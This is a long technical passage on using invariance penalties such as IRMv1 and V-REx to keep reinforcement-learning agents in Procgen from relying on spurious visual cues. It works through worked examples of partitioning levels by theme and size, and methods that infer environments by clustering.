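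Their method for linear problems first finds the variables that predict the reward equally well in every environment, then the variables that predict those, and so on back through the reward's ancestors. With three variables and three environments, it dropped the one irrelevant variable and made no error when that variable took new values. An ordinary linear model gave the irrelevant variable some weight, so the model's error could grow without limit.

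These results are encouraging for themes, but a plain background colour is much simpler than Procgen's artwork. *Visual Transfer for Reinforcement Learning via Wasserstein Domain Confusion* (Roy and Konidaris, 2020) criticises MISA for having to reconstruct the image. Small objects, which in many games include the player's character, contribute little to the reconstruction error, so the model may ignore them.

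### How much a theme partition can gain in Procgen

According to the US Army Research Lab, Procgen draws factors such as the background and the sprites independently for each level. A layout cue should therefore be equally reliable with every background, apart from chance differences. For such cues, grouping levels by background is no better than grouping them at random. The flower in the 200-level example was detectable only because its reliability depended on the theme.

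Partitioning levels by visual theme can expose image features whose meaning depends on the artwork. For example, a dark patch ahead might indicate a chasm against a bright sky but mean nothing in a cave. An agent that jumps at dark patches would then make more errors in the cave levels than in the bright-sky levels.

Roy and Konidaris measured how much visual themes matter by modifying Procgen so that the training and test themes had the same rules and differed only in appearance. In the easy versions of CoinRun and Chaser, all the methods they tested, including ordinary PPO, scored about as well on the test theme as on the training theme, so an invariance penalty across themes would have little to correct there.

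Other games left more room for improvement. The paper's own method, which uses images from the test theme to make the agent's internal features similar in both themes, beat the other methods on the test theme in 14 of the 16 games in easy mode and 12 in hard mode, this time including CoinRun. An experimenter should therefore check that an ordinary agent's score falls on unseen themes before building environments to prevent it.

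### When the model can recognise the theme

A theme is visible in almost every frame, so the model can detect which environment it is in and use that to avoid the penalty. In the squared-error version of the 200-level example, no single positive weight on the flower suited both themes, but a model that detects the theme can use a weight of 0.9 in theme A and 0.5 in theme B.

Each weight is optimal in its own theme, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero. The flower has losses of 0.19 and 0.75 in the two themes, a total of 0.94. The causal cue has a loss of 0.75 in both, a total of 1.5. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for the flower at every $\lambda$.

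V-REx penalizes the difference between 0.19 and 0.75, but the model can shrink that difference by making worse use of the flower in theme A. For $\beta$ above about 3.6, the best result this way is $1.5 - 1/\beta$. That is always slightly below the causal cue's 1.5, so a large $\beta$ makes the model perform worse without making the causal cue preferable. Both learned weights may also be wrong on a third theme.

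Closing this loophole requires removing information about the theme from the network's representation. MISA's classifier does this, and *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Li, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar one with four training backgrounds as its labels. If the representation contains nothing about the theme, the model again has to give the flower the same weight in every theme, and the penalty works as in the original example.

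### Cues that every theme shares

Using themes as environments does not penalize a layout cue that works equally well in every theme. Suppose that in the 200-level game, the correct path is the one with more crates in 90% of the levels of each theme. If the crates don't cause the path to be correct, a new generator could place them differently. But the crate rule has a loss of 0.1 in both environments, so its V-REx variance is zero. The causal cue is right in only 75% of levels, so the crate rule has a lower penalized loss for every value of $\beta$.

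The timer in *Sonic* and the coin at the right-hand end of CoinRun levels can survive for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for a variable that has the same value in every training environment. A representation that includes the variable passes any test of invariance on the training data, but it can fail in a new environment where the variable changes. They conclude that the training environments must contain enough interventions.

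### Crossing two factors

Partitioning by a second factor may expose a cue that is equally reliable in every theme. If the crate rule is right in 98% of small layouts and 82% of large ones, a partition by size gives the rule a variance of 0.0064 across environments, provided the sizes are balanced in difficulty. Crossing the two factors makes each combination, such as small layouts with theme A, a separate environment.

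Crossing theme with size can also detect a cue that splitting by either factor alone would miss. Suppose a cue is right in 90% of small theme A levels and large theme B levels, but in 60% of large theme A levels and small theme B levels. With 50 levels in each of the four combinations, the cue is right in 75% of levels for each theme and each size, so the variance of the loss is zero whether the levels are split by theme or by size. The four crossed environments have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which give a variance of 0.0225.

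The drawback is that the environments are smaller. The table applies the earlier formula for chance differences to the causal cue, which is wrong in a quarter of the 200 levels.

| Themes × layout sizes | Environments | Levels in each | Frames in each per easy-mode round | Chance penalty on the causal cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 50 | 4,096 | 0.0028 |
| 4 × 2 | 8 | 25 | 2,048 | 0.0066 |
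| 3 × 3 | 9 | about 22 | about 1,820 | 0.0075 |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 12 or 13 | 1,024 | 0.0141 |

When 200 levels are split into 16 environments, chance alone gives the causal cue a larger penalty than the 0.01 that the flower received under the split by theme. The environments will also be uneven in practice. If each level is assigned at random, the smallest environment will typically contain about seven levels. Two factors with two values each seem to be the practical limit for 200 levels.

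Crossing theme and size also adds less information than the same number of independent environments would. If each factor shifts the spurious features by a fixed amount, regardless of the other factor, the shift in the fourth combination can be calculated from the other three. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the four cells then count as three environments and can rule out two spurious dimensions instead of three.

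When interactions between the factors seem unlikely, an experimenter can compute one penalty across themes and another across sizes, then add the two. Each comparison then has 100 levels on each side. This approach would miss the cue in the last example, which can be detected only with the crossed partition.

### Generating levels so that a cue varies

The generator can supply more than the first 200 seeds, so an experimenter could inspect 2,000, record their themes and sizes, and keep 50 levels for each of four combinations of theme and size. The agent would still train on 200 levels, but with equal numbers from each combination. C-Procgen also lets the experimenter set parameters directly and change them between episodes. With either method, scores can't be compared with those from the standard training set. Tan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with C-Procgen, which has no standard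 settings for comparing algorithms.

An experimenter who suspects a particular cue can use the generator to change how reliable it is. In the table, the flower stays right in 95% of A levels while its reliability in B is lowered. The causal cue has a total loss of 0.50 throughout.

| Flower right in theme B | Total loss following the flower | V-REx variance | $\beta$ needed to prefer the causal cue |
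|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.30 | 0.0100 | above 20 |
| 65% | 0.40 | 0.0225 | above 4.4 |
| 55% | 0.50 | 0.0400 | any positive value |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.0506 | none, since ordinary training prefers it |

A moderate change in the levels thus makes it much easier for the penalty to succeed, and a slightly larger change makes the penalty unnecessary. If the experimenter knows the cue and controls the generator, making the flower uninformative in every level is simpler than using the penalty. The penalty is more useful when the experimenter can vary a broad factor, such as the theme, but doesn't know which features of the image depend on it. Sonar and colleagues suggest randomising such factors automatically to produce new environments, for example with keys of many colours.

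For themes, the cleanest design would draw every training layout in both themes, with one environment per theme. A rule based only on the layout would then have the same true loss in both environments, so chance differences between levels would disappear, leaving only the noise from a limited number of episodes. Any other difference in loss would come from the artwork. The agent would still see only 200 layouts, and this partition could not detect any layout cue, because each cue would be equally reliable in both environments.

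## Environments inferred by clustering

An experimenter can't always name a factor to split on. The generator may not output its settings, or a cue's reliability may vary with something nobody recorded. An algorithm then has to infer the environments from the data. The best-known approach is to train an ordinary model and group the data by the model's errors. This works well if the model relies on a spurious feature, but if it relies on the right feature, the penalty discourages using it.

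### How the inference works

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced the method, usually called EIIL. It has four steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$ on the pooled data, without a penalty.
2. Freeze it.
3. Give each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and adjust these probabilities until the frozen model's penalty is as large as possible.
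4. Draw each example's environment from its probabilities, and train a new model from scratch with an invariance penalty between the environments.

With two environments and $N$ examples, the third step solves

$$\mathbf{q}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{q}} \sum_{e \in \{1,2\}} \Big\| \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w \cdot \tilde\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \Big\|$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. This is the IRMv1 penalty without the square. Normally the environments stay fixed and training changes the model to shrink the penalty. Here the model stays fixed and the assignment changes to increase it.

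The early evidence came from Colored MNIST, in which a model has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. Ordinary training reached 13.8% test accuracy, IRM reached 65.5% with the true environments, and EIIL reached 68.4% without them. EIIL's lead over IRM is about as large as the reported uncertainty, but even matching IRM was notable.

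EIIL can do this because the original environments differ only slightly. For images of a given colour, the average label (0 or 1) differs by 0.1 between the environments. If one environment instead holds the images whose colour and label agree and the other holds the rest, the difference is 1, the largest possible.

### The 200 levels again

In the 200-level example, ordinary training produces a model that follows the flower, Z. With the correct path and the flower coded as +1 or −1 and squared error as the loss, the best such model predicts 0.7 times the flower. The derivative of its loss with respect to $w$ is −0.42 in each of the 170 levels where the flower is right and 2.38 in each of the 30 where it is wrong. The derivatives sum to zero over all 200 levels, so the objective is largest when one environment contains all the levels with negative derivatives and the other contains all the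 levels with positive ones. Its value is then 0.71, compared with 0.28 for the partition by theme.

The table gives the V-REx results for this split and for the split produced if the reference model follows the causal cue, X. Both are for the case where the two cues fail independently.

| Reference model follows | Environments | Losses following Z | Variance for Z | Losses following X | Variance for X |
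|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 170 and 30 levels | 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 in both | 0 |
| X | 150 and 50 levels | 0.15 in both | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the flower's penalty is 25 times its penalty under the partition by theme, and the causal cue has none. In the second row, only the causal cue has a penalty. The algorithm is the same in both cases, and its output does not show which case has occurred.

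In the first row, the V-REx objective is $1 + 0.25\beta$ for Z and $0.50$ for X, so X has the lower objective even at $\beta = 0$. As with the four levels in which the coin was moved, much of the benefit comes from giving a few levels more weight, which an experimenter could do without a penalty.

The result also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose both cues tend to fail in levels with many off-screen dangers, so that X is wrong in 15 of the 30 levels where the flower fails and in 35 of the other 170. X's losses in the two environments are then 0.50 and 0.21, with a variance of about 0.022. X still beats Z at every $\beta$, but if up is right half the time in both environments, an agent that always goes up has a lower objective than either once $\beta$ exceeds about 14.

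### Choosing a reference model

Creager and colleagues tested this dependence by changing the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST. When more than 20% of labels are wrong, colour predicts the label better than shape, so the reference model learns colour and EIIL matches or beats IRM. When less than 10% are wrong, the reference model learns shape and EIIL fails. EIIL did well at every level of label noise when they replaced the reference model with a hand-coded one that used only colour, but writing such a model requires already knowing the spurious feature.

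Stopping the reference model's training early may help. On Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, EIIL worked better with a reference model that wasn't fully trained, probably because networks learn the background first. Combined with a method that minimises the worst environment's loss, EIIL raised accuracy on the hardest group of pictures from 60.3% to 78.7%.

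Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, had less success with EIIL on the same task. In their set-up it scored 68.6% on the hardest group, compared with 72.8% for ordinary training. They also found that using ordinary validation data to choose the reference model can lead to the wrong choice. A reference model trained for 500 steps led to slightly higher validation accuracy than one trained for 100 steps (95.8% against 94.7%), but to worse test results.

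Game agents can memorise their training levels. The CoinRun agent that Bertran and colleagues trained on 500 levels failed in fewer than 3% of its episodes on those levels. A similar reference model trained on 200 levels would fail on about five of them, too few to form an environment. One remedy is to train the reference model on half the levels, record its errors on the other half, and then swap the halves. The model could still apply a rule like "follow the flower" to the held-out half, where a memorised route wouldn't work.

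The inference step can also produce a useless split. Creager and colleagues show that, in a two-class problem, putting all examples of one class in the first environment and all of the other class in the second also maximises the violation of invariance. In a game, one environment would contain the moments when the agent should jump and the other the moments when it shouldn't. No set of features could make the right action equally predictable in both, so the split doesn't help identify which features are spurious.

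### Why the data alone are not enough

A better algorithm can't remove the dependence on the reference model, because pooled examples and their labels don't determine which features are invariant. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan et al., 2022) proves this with a counterexample that uses the same success rates as the 200-level game, so it applies to that game too.

In that game, X is right in 75% of the levels and Z in 85%. If their errors are independent, both cues are right in 63.75% of levels, only X in 11.25%, only Z in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Two different games could produce these figures:

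- X is the causal cue and is right 75% of the time in both hidden environments. Z is spurious and is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- Z is the causal cue and is right 85% of the time in both. X is spurious and is right 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

Both games produce the same pooled data, so any algorithm that is given only those data must return the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one. Lin and colleagues generalise this to other distributions. For a process that generates the pooled data, there is another that generates the same data but has different invariant features.

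They also built a dataset, MCOLOR, for the second case, in which colour determines the label and shape is spurious. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Colored MNIST (shape is invariant) | MCOLOR (colour is invariant) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL does badly on MCOLOR because ordinary training has already found the right feature there. Only IRM, which is also given the environment labels, does well on both. EIIL in effect assumes that whatever an ordinary model learns first is spurious. That may be a reasonable guess for the background in a photograph, but it doesn't hold for every task.

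### Adding metadata

ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, gets the missing information from metadata, such as the time or place at which somebody took a photograph. Call this metadata $U$. Instead of giving every example its own free probability, ZIN learns a function $q_k(U)$ that assigns examples to $K$ environments on the basis of the metadata alone. It solves

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{q,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi) - R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

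$\Phi$ extracts features, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments, and $\omega_k$ is a separate classifier for environment $k$. $R$ is the average loss, and $R_k$ is the same average with each example weighted by $q_k(U)$. The bracket measures how much a separate classifier would reduce the loss in environment $k$, which is zero if the features are invariant.

The metadata must meet two conditions. Here $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ is the remaining uncertainty about the right answer, $X_v$ is the invariant features, and $X_s$ is any single spurious feature.

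1. $H(Y \mid X_v, q(U)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$ for every possible $q$. Once the invariant features are known, no grouping based on the metadata may help to predict the answer.
2. $H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, q(U)) \geq C$ for some $q$ and some $C > 0$. For each spurious feature, at least one grouping must change what the feature predicts.

Under some further assumptions, these conditions are sufficient for ZIN to find the invariant features, and they are also necessary. The proofs cover selecting features from a list and combining features linearly, but not a deep network that works from pixels.

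EIIL violates the first condition. It can assign each example to any environment independently, so some grouping can make even the causal cue look unstable, as in the second row of the table for the 200 levels. Allowing only groupings that can be defined using the metadata prevents this.

In a simulation where a spurious feature's reliability changed over time, ZIN used time as metadata and scored 85.4% in the worst test environment. IRM with the true environments scored 85.5%, ordinary training 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%. In a test of smile detection on photographs of faces, where gender was the spurious feature, ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one annotated attribute, the same as ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven.

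### Metadata for game levels

For a game, the first condition rules out metadata that directly affect the right action or result from it. The table applies both conditions to some quantities an experimenter could record for each level.

| Metadata | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Visual theme | Holds if objects that look different behave alike | Holds for the flower, but not for cues that are equally reliable in every theme |
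| Layout size | Can hold for actions, but fails for values | May hold for cues such as a timer |
| Seed, in broad ranges | Holds apart from chance differences | Fails |
| Seed, with a free choice for each level | Fails | Holds |
| Number of off-screen dangers | Fails, because dangers help determine the right path | Irrelevant once the first fails |
| The agent's return on the level | Fails, because it shows whether a cue was right | Irrelevant once the first fails |

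The theme is again the best candidate. Unlike a fixed partition, ZIN can learn how to group many themes. It could sort 40 backgrounds into two environments without the experimenter guessing which property of the backgrounds matters.

But this freedom is risky with only 200 levels. If each background has five levels, sorting the backgrounds into two halves by the causal cue's errors gives that cue a V-REx variance of about 0.02 by chance alone, twice the flower's variance under the partition by theme. Lin and colleagues recommend using as much metadata as the first condition allows, but their datasets have far more independent examples than a Procgen training set has levels. A few coarse attributes, such as brightness and layout size, seem safer.

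### Inferring environments while the model trains

EDNIL, a method by Huang and colleagues, infers environments without needing a fixed reference model. It uses a network with one output head per environment and assigns each example mainly to the head that predicts it best. The network trains alongside an invariant model, which has an IRM penalty. One added term in the network's loss keeps the environments from simply matching the labels, and another discourages splits in which the invariant model's loss differs between environments.

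On a version of Colored MNIST with 20% wrong labels, EDNIL scored 75.2% in the worst test environment, the same as IRM with an ideal partition, while EIIL scored 63.1%. On a census dataset, removing EDNIL's label term cut worst-case accuracy from 77.5% to 41.3%, about the same as with ordinary training.

EDNIL is less sensitive to its starting point than EIIL, but the impossibility result still applies to it. In the 200-level game, one head could follow the flower while the other always takes the opposite path, and together they would fit all 200 levels perfectly. Two heads that did the same with the causal cue would fit them equally well. Which solution EDNIL learns must therefore depend on the network's inductive biases or its starting point.

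*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers environments from an earlier stage of the model's own training, because a separate reference model may represent the data quite differently from the model that the penalty later trains. It first trains the model without a penalty, then measures how much closer each example lies to the average representation of its own class than to that of the other class. It splits the examples at the median of this margin and applies an invariance penalty between the halves.

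In the 200-level example, the low-margin half would contain the 30 levels where the flower fails and 70 where it works. The flower's loss is then 0.3 in that half and 0 in the other, and $\beta$ has to exceed about 9 for the objective to favor the causal cue. The signal is much weaker than with the 170–30 split, but each environment has 100 levels, so chance differences are smaller.

Among methods with the same access to group labels, ProME raised average worst-group accuracy across three standard datasets from 83.9% to 87.0%. It trains the representation without group labels but needs them in the validation data to fit the final classifier and select the model. For a game, the experimenter would need some levels for which they already know when the spurious cue fails.

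### Levels, episodes or frames

All four methods come from supervised learning, where examples are separate items. An agent produces frames, and assigning each frame to an environment individually could split them by difficulty. In CoinRun, most errors probably occur just before an obstacle, so an error-based split would put obstacles in one environment and open ground in the other. If a good model errs on 25% of obstacle frames and 1% of the rest, its V-REx variance is 0.0144, more than the flower's 0.01 under the partition by theme. The model would then be penalized because obstacles are hard.

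It is better to give every frame of a level the same assignment. For $L$ levels with $n_l$ frames each, the inner sum of EIIL's objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} q_l(e)\,\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{t=1}^{n_l} \ell\big(w\cdot\tilde\Phi(x_{l,t}),\,y_{l,t}\big)$$

This leaves 200 assignments to infer, compared with 16,384 in a round of single frames. Both environments also contain the beginnings of levels and the ends of those the agent completes.

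Even then, the inferred environments can reflect noise. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of frames in every level, and each level supplies four effective samples. Splitting the levels at the median of their measured errors gives a V-REx penalty of about 0.025 on the same frames, although the true penalty is zero. The experimenter should therefore infer the environments from one set of episodes and compute the penalty on another.

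Levels are a more suitable unit to cluster than episodes. Because the agent samples its actions, it may finish a level once and die early the next time. Clustering by errors or returns could then put the two episodes in different environments, even though they share the same level, theme and cues. Episodes are the natural unit only for factors that vary between them, such as hidden changes in the game's dynamics.

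### What the clusters may track instead

A clustering algorithm groups data by whatever varies most, which may be unrelated to spurious features. Difficulty is the most likely problem because an ordinary agent makes more mistakes in hard levels, so an error-based split may group levels by difficulty. The invariance penalty can then discourage the agent from using the causal cue.

In *Cross-Trajectory Representation Learning for Zero-Shot Generalization in RL*, Mazoure, MacAlpine and colleagues (2021) clustered short samples of an agent's observations and actions while it trained on 200 Procgen levels. The clusters reflected the agent's position, its sequence of actions and the presence of enemies. In BigFish, they separated moments with many fish from moments with few. These differences concern the agent's situation and progress, so using the clusters as environments would be about as unhelpful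 as separating obstacles from open ground.

Clusters can also reflect the agent's skill. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups recorded episodes by the policy that produced them, and some of its test data mix episodes from a moderately good policy and an expert one. If such clusters were used as environments for an invariance penalty, they would differ in how well the agent played, even on the same levels.

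The choice of features can prevent some of this. *ConTraIRL* (2026) describes a method that learns rewards from expert demonstrations by simulated robots whose joints function differently. The main experiments use recordings already labelled with this difference, but a separate test inferred the labels by clustering. The clustering used only the joint values, to reduce the influence of the robot's goal and the phase of its movement. The test then assigned each recording to the cluster that contained most of its states. This gave the right label for 95.6% of recordings, but the researchers knew which features mattered and how many clusters to look for.

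For Procgen, an experimenter could cluster the first frame of each level. The seed fixes this frame, so it doesn't depend on the agent's policy. The background covers much of the image, so the clusters would probably approximate visual themes. This would be a simple way to group levels by theme when the generator doesn't output the theme, and the experimenter could easily check the clusters by looking at the 200 images.

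### Clustering in reinforcement learning so far

In *Divide-and-Conquer Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Ghosh, Singh and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the starting states of robot tasks into four groups. They trained one policy per group, penalized divergence between the policies, and regularly merged them into a single policy. They aimed to make learning easier by reducing gradient noise, so the method doesn't look for features that are stable across the groups.

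The Procgen method of Mazoure and colleagues also uses clusters without an invariance penalty, which would compare losses between them. It trains the agent's representation to give consistent clusters and to predict one trajectory from others in neighbouring clusters. After 8 million steps, it scored higher than PPO on new levels in 13 of the 16 games, including 7.7 against 4.7 in StarPilot, though it did worse in Miner (6.5 against 8.7). Without the clustering loss, the StarPilot score fell to 4.9. Clusters can therefore help an agent generalise, in this case by bringing similar behaviour closer together in the representation.

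| Method | What it groups | Use of the groups | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | Single examples | Training across environments | Yes |
| ZIN | Examples, by metadata | Comparing shared and separate classifiers | Yes |
| EDNIL | Single examples | Training across environments | Yes |
| ProME | Single examples | Training across environments | Yes |
| Divide-and-conquer | Starting states | One policy per group, later merged | No |
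| Cross-trajectory learning | Parts of episodes | Shaping the representation | No |

*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) comes closer to the per-level approach. It infers an environment for each trajectory and doesn't need the number of environments in advance, but it trains a model to predict a system's dynamics rather than a policy. It assigns environments to minimise the model's loss, whereas EIIL assigns them to maximise a penalty.

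Research on invariant policies often takes the environments as given. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (2023) and *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) both do this for contextual bandits, in which the agent makes a single choice in each situation. The second paper also identifies a case that needs no partition. If knowing the environment does not help predict the reward once the observed features and the action are known, ordinary learning on the pooled data can find a policy that is optimal in every environment.

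The evidence for combining inferred environments with IRMv1 or V-REx comes mainly from supervised learning, so trying the combination on game levels is an experiment in its own right.

### Refreshing the environments

In supervised learning, the data stay the same, so inferring environments once may be enough. An agent's data change as its policy improves, so levels that once caused errors may stop causing them, and new errors may appear in sections it couldn't reach before.

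Mazoure and colleagues found some evidence that fixing clusters early is harmful. In three games, the setting that made the clusters settle fastest didn't necessarily give the best test scores. They conjecture that such clusters can't adapt as the policy improves. A method that learned its clusters beforehand and then froze them also did worse overall, though it differed in other ways.

Refreshing can go wrong if the penalised model becomes the new reference model. In the 200-level game, the first reference model follows the flower, and training with the resulting split makes the new model follow the causal cue. If that model becomes the reference, its errors produce the 150–50 split, which penalises the causal cue and leads the next model back to the flower. Creager and colleagues tried alternating between inference and training, without benefit. They note that it is difficult to make the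 learned invariances hold across all the environments found along the way.

The safer procedure is to keep a separate reference model that never receives the penalty. At each refresh, the experimenter trains this model on recent episodes, infers a new assignment of levels, and keeps that assignment until the next refresh. EDNIL's second added term serves a similar purpose. Once the invariant model relies on the causal cue, the term discourages splitting the levels by that cue's errors. But if the invariant model still relies on the flower, the term discourages the split that would reveal that reliance.

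Assigning whole levels also makes refreshing easier. Alesiani, Yu and Niepert point out in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) that IRM needs data from all environments at once, which is a problem when environments arrive one after another. Environments made of old episodes have this problem, because the policy that produced the episodes no longer exists. But the agent can replay any level under its current policy, so environments made of levels remain available throughout training.

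## Computing the penalty and testing the partition

After assigning every level to an environment, the experimenter still has to choose which loss the penalty compares across environments and when to apply the penalty. A poor choice of either can make a good partition useless. A few tests, some of which need no retraining, can then show whether the partition exposes differences between environments and whether the penalty acts on them.

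### Which loss to compare

Comparing returns makes V-REx also penalise differences in difficulty between levels, although return seems the natural quantity to compare because training aims to raise it.

The simulations in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* show how much differences in target noise between environments can affect V-REx. In the four simulations where the target was equally noisy in every environment, the average squared error of V-REx's weights never exceeded 0.008. In one simulation where target noise varied, its error on the causal weights was 7.8, compared with 0.04 for IRM.

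*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) derives the reason. Let $b$ be the weight a model gives to a cue, $L_e$ its loss in environment $e$ when $b = 0$, $c_e$ the strength of the cue's link to the target there, and $q_e$ the spread of the cue. For small $b$, the V-REx penalty is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(L_e) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(L_e, c_e)\,b + \big[\mathrm{Var}(c_e) + \mathrm{Cov}(L_e, q_e)\big]\,b^2$$

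If the baseline losses $L_e$ are equal, both covariances are zero and the penalty grows with $b^2$, as it should. If the cue is stronger in the harder environments, the middle term is negative for positive $b$, so the penalty at first shrinks as reliance on the cue increases.

For example, in the 200-level case, a model that predicts $b$ times the flower has a squared-error loss of $1 - 1.8b + b^2$ in theme A and $1 - b + b^2$ in theme B, so its V-REx penalty is $0.16b^2$, which is zero only at $b = 0$. Adding unpredictable noise with a variance of 0.4 to the target in theme A changes the penalty to $(0.2 - 0.4b)^2$. This is zero at $b = 0.5$, so a strong penalty now makes the model use the flower. This kind of noise doesn't change the IRMv1 penalty, because that penalty doesn't include the baseline loss.

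*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) writes out the gradient of V-REx. With the formula used here, each environment's gradient has the factor

$$1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}\,(R_e - \bar R)$$

where $\bar R$ is the average loss over the $m$ environments. The factor is negative when a loss is more than $m/2\beta$ below the average, and training then raises that loss. With two environments and $\beta = 20$, the margin is 0.05. This is why, in the earlier example of grouping by difficulty, the error rate on easy levels rose until it was 30%, against 40% on hard ones.

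Balancing difficulty may not be enough if the environments contain different mixes of obstacles. Suppose a good agent errs at 30% of wide chasms and 10% of narrow ones. If half the chasms are wide in one environment and a fifth in the other, its losses are 0.20 and 0.14. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) shows that V-REx fails to learn the invariant classifier in such a case, and proposes weighting the examples before comparing losses. Here, weighting the chasms to give both environments the same mix would make the losses equal, but the experimenter would need to know which chasms are wide.

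Reward prediction, which Krueger and colleagues used, avoids some of the trouble with returns because the model doesn't have to play well to predict the next few rewards. It suits games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish, but is less suited to CoinRun, where the only reward comes with the coin. In a CoinRun episode of 50 frames, a network that predicts the next three rewards has a non-zero target in about three frames, so a network that always predicts zero is right 94% of the time. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) applies an invariance penalty to a reward function learned from demonstrations, then tests that function by using it to train new policies on simulated robots with altered dynamics. This is a useful precedent for penalising a model of the reward instead of the agent's return.

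Value error is a poor choice for the penalty because, as explained earlier, it rewards recognising the level. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that a policy can generalise badly if it shares a network with the value estimate. In Garcin and colleagues' Procgen experiments, separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters. But separation doesn't fully isolate the policy, because PPO uses the value estimates to judge which actions went well. When Garcin and colleagues added another objective to the value network alone, it changed the data the policy collected, usually for the worse. A penalty on value error could also affect the policy's data in this way.

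PPO's policy loss isn't suitable either. It measures the current policy's improvement over the policy that collected the data. At the start of each round the two policies are identical, so the loss reflects only how much better or worse the actions turned out than the value network predicted. Comparing the loss between environments therefore mostly compares the value network's errors.

For most Procgen games, the best option is probably the error in predicting a teacher's action, which is closest to the "right action" of the detection condition. The teacher could be a planner that tries out moves in the simulator, or an agent already trained on the same levels. A trained agent will have memorised some blind jumps, so it's safer to average several teachers trained on different subsets of the levels.

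Changing the penalty can also change which partition is best. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) describes a method that creates environments by transforming the data to suit each penalty. Its IRM version looks for environments whose spurious correlations conflict, while its V-REx version favours environments that are as diverse as possible but still learnable.

### Sampling and batch size

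Each minibatch should contain equal numbers of frames from every environment, and the two halves of an unbiased estimate have to come from separate episodes, as explained earlier. Computing the penalty on a minibatch uses only an eighth of the frames in a round but keeps much more than an eighth of the information, because randomly chosen frames lie further apart in time and are less correlated. With two environments and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring frames, one environment's 8,192 frames are equivalent to about 431 independent ones, and a random 1,024 of them are equivalent to about 315.

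Small batches may even be better. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, noticed that researchers usually trained IRM methods on Colored MNIST with all 50,000 images in one batch. Batches of 1,024 improved all seven methods they tested:

| Method | Average accuracy, full batch | Average accuracy, small batches | Best-to-worst gap, full batch | Best-to-worst gap, small batches |
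|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 68.3% | 3.4 points | 2.0 points |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 68.4% | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |

The gap is the difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest of 19 test environments. Three techniques for improving large-batch training helped less than using small batches. The researchers attribute this to large batches lacking the randomness that lets training escape poor solutions. Procgen's usual minibatches of 2,048 frames are already near the better size, so there is little reason to compute the penalty on a whole round at once. The gains are modest, though, and MNIST images aren't correlated the way game frames are.

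### When to apply the penalty

Krueger and colleagues found both penalties very sensitive to when their weight was increased. On Colored MNIST, an abrupt increase after about 100 passes through the data worked best. If they increased the weight before the model had learned any predictive features, the penalty pushed the model towards a constant output. If they waited too long, the model had begun to memorise its training images.

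The penalties stop working when a network memorises its training data. Krueger and colleagues trained a deep network without any penalty, and both the IRMv1 and the V-REx terms eventually fell towards zero because the network fitted nearly every training image. Once all the losses are close to zero, the differences between them are small too, and so are their gradients.

Yoshida and Slavakis prove a version of this for IRMv1 in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. If the losses in all environments add up to at most $\delta$, then in every environment

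$$\big|\nabla_w R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|^2 \le 2L\delta$$

where $L$ limits how fast the derivative can change with $w$. For squared error and predictions of +1 or −1, $L$ is 2, so a total loss of 0.01 keeps each environment's penalty below 0.04, whatever features the model uses.

Game agents reach this state easily. The CoinRun agent described earlier failed in fewer than 3% of episodes on its 500 training levels. If an agent's average error is 0.03 across two equal environments, the V-REx variance is at most 0.0009, which occurs when all the errors fall in one environment. That is less than a tenth of the flower's penalty under the partition by theme. Training scores don't reveal this. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. In most games, the agents became competent on the first several levels but did far worse when the levels came in random order.

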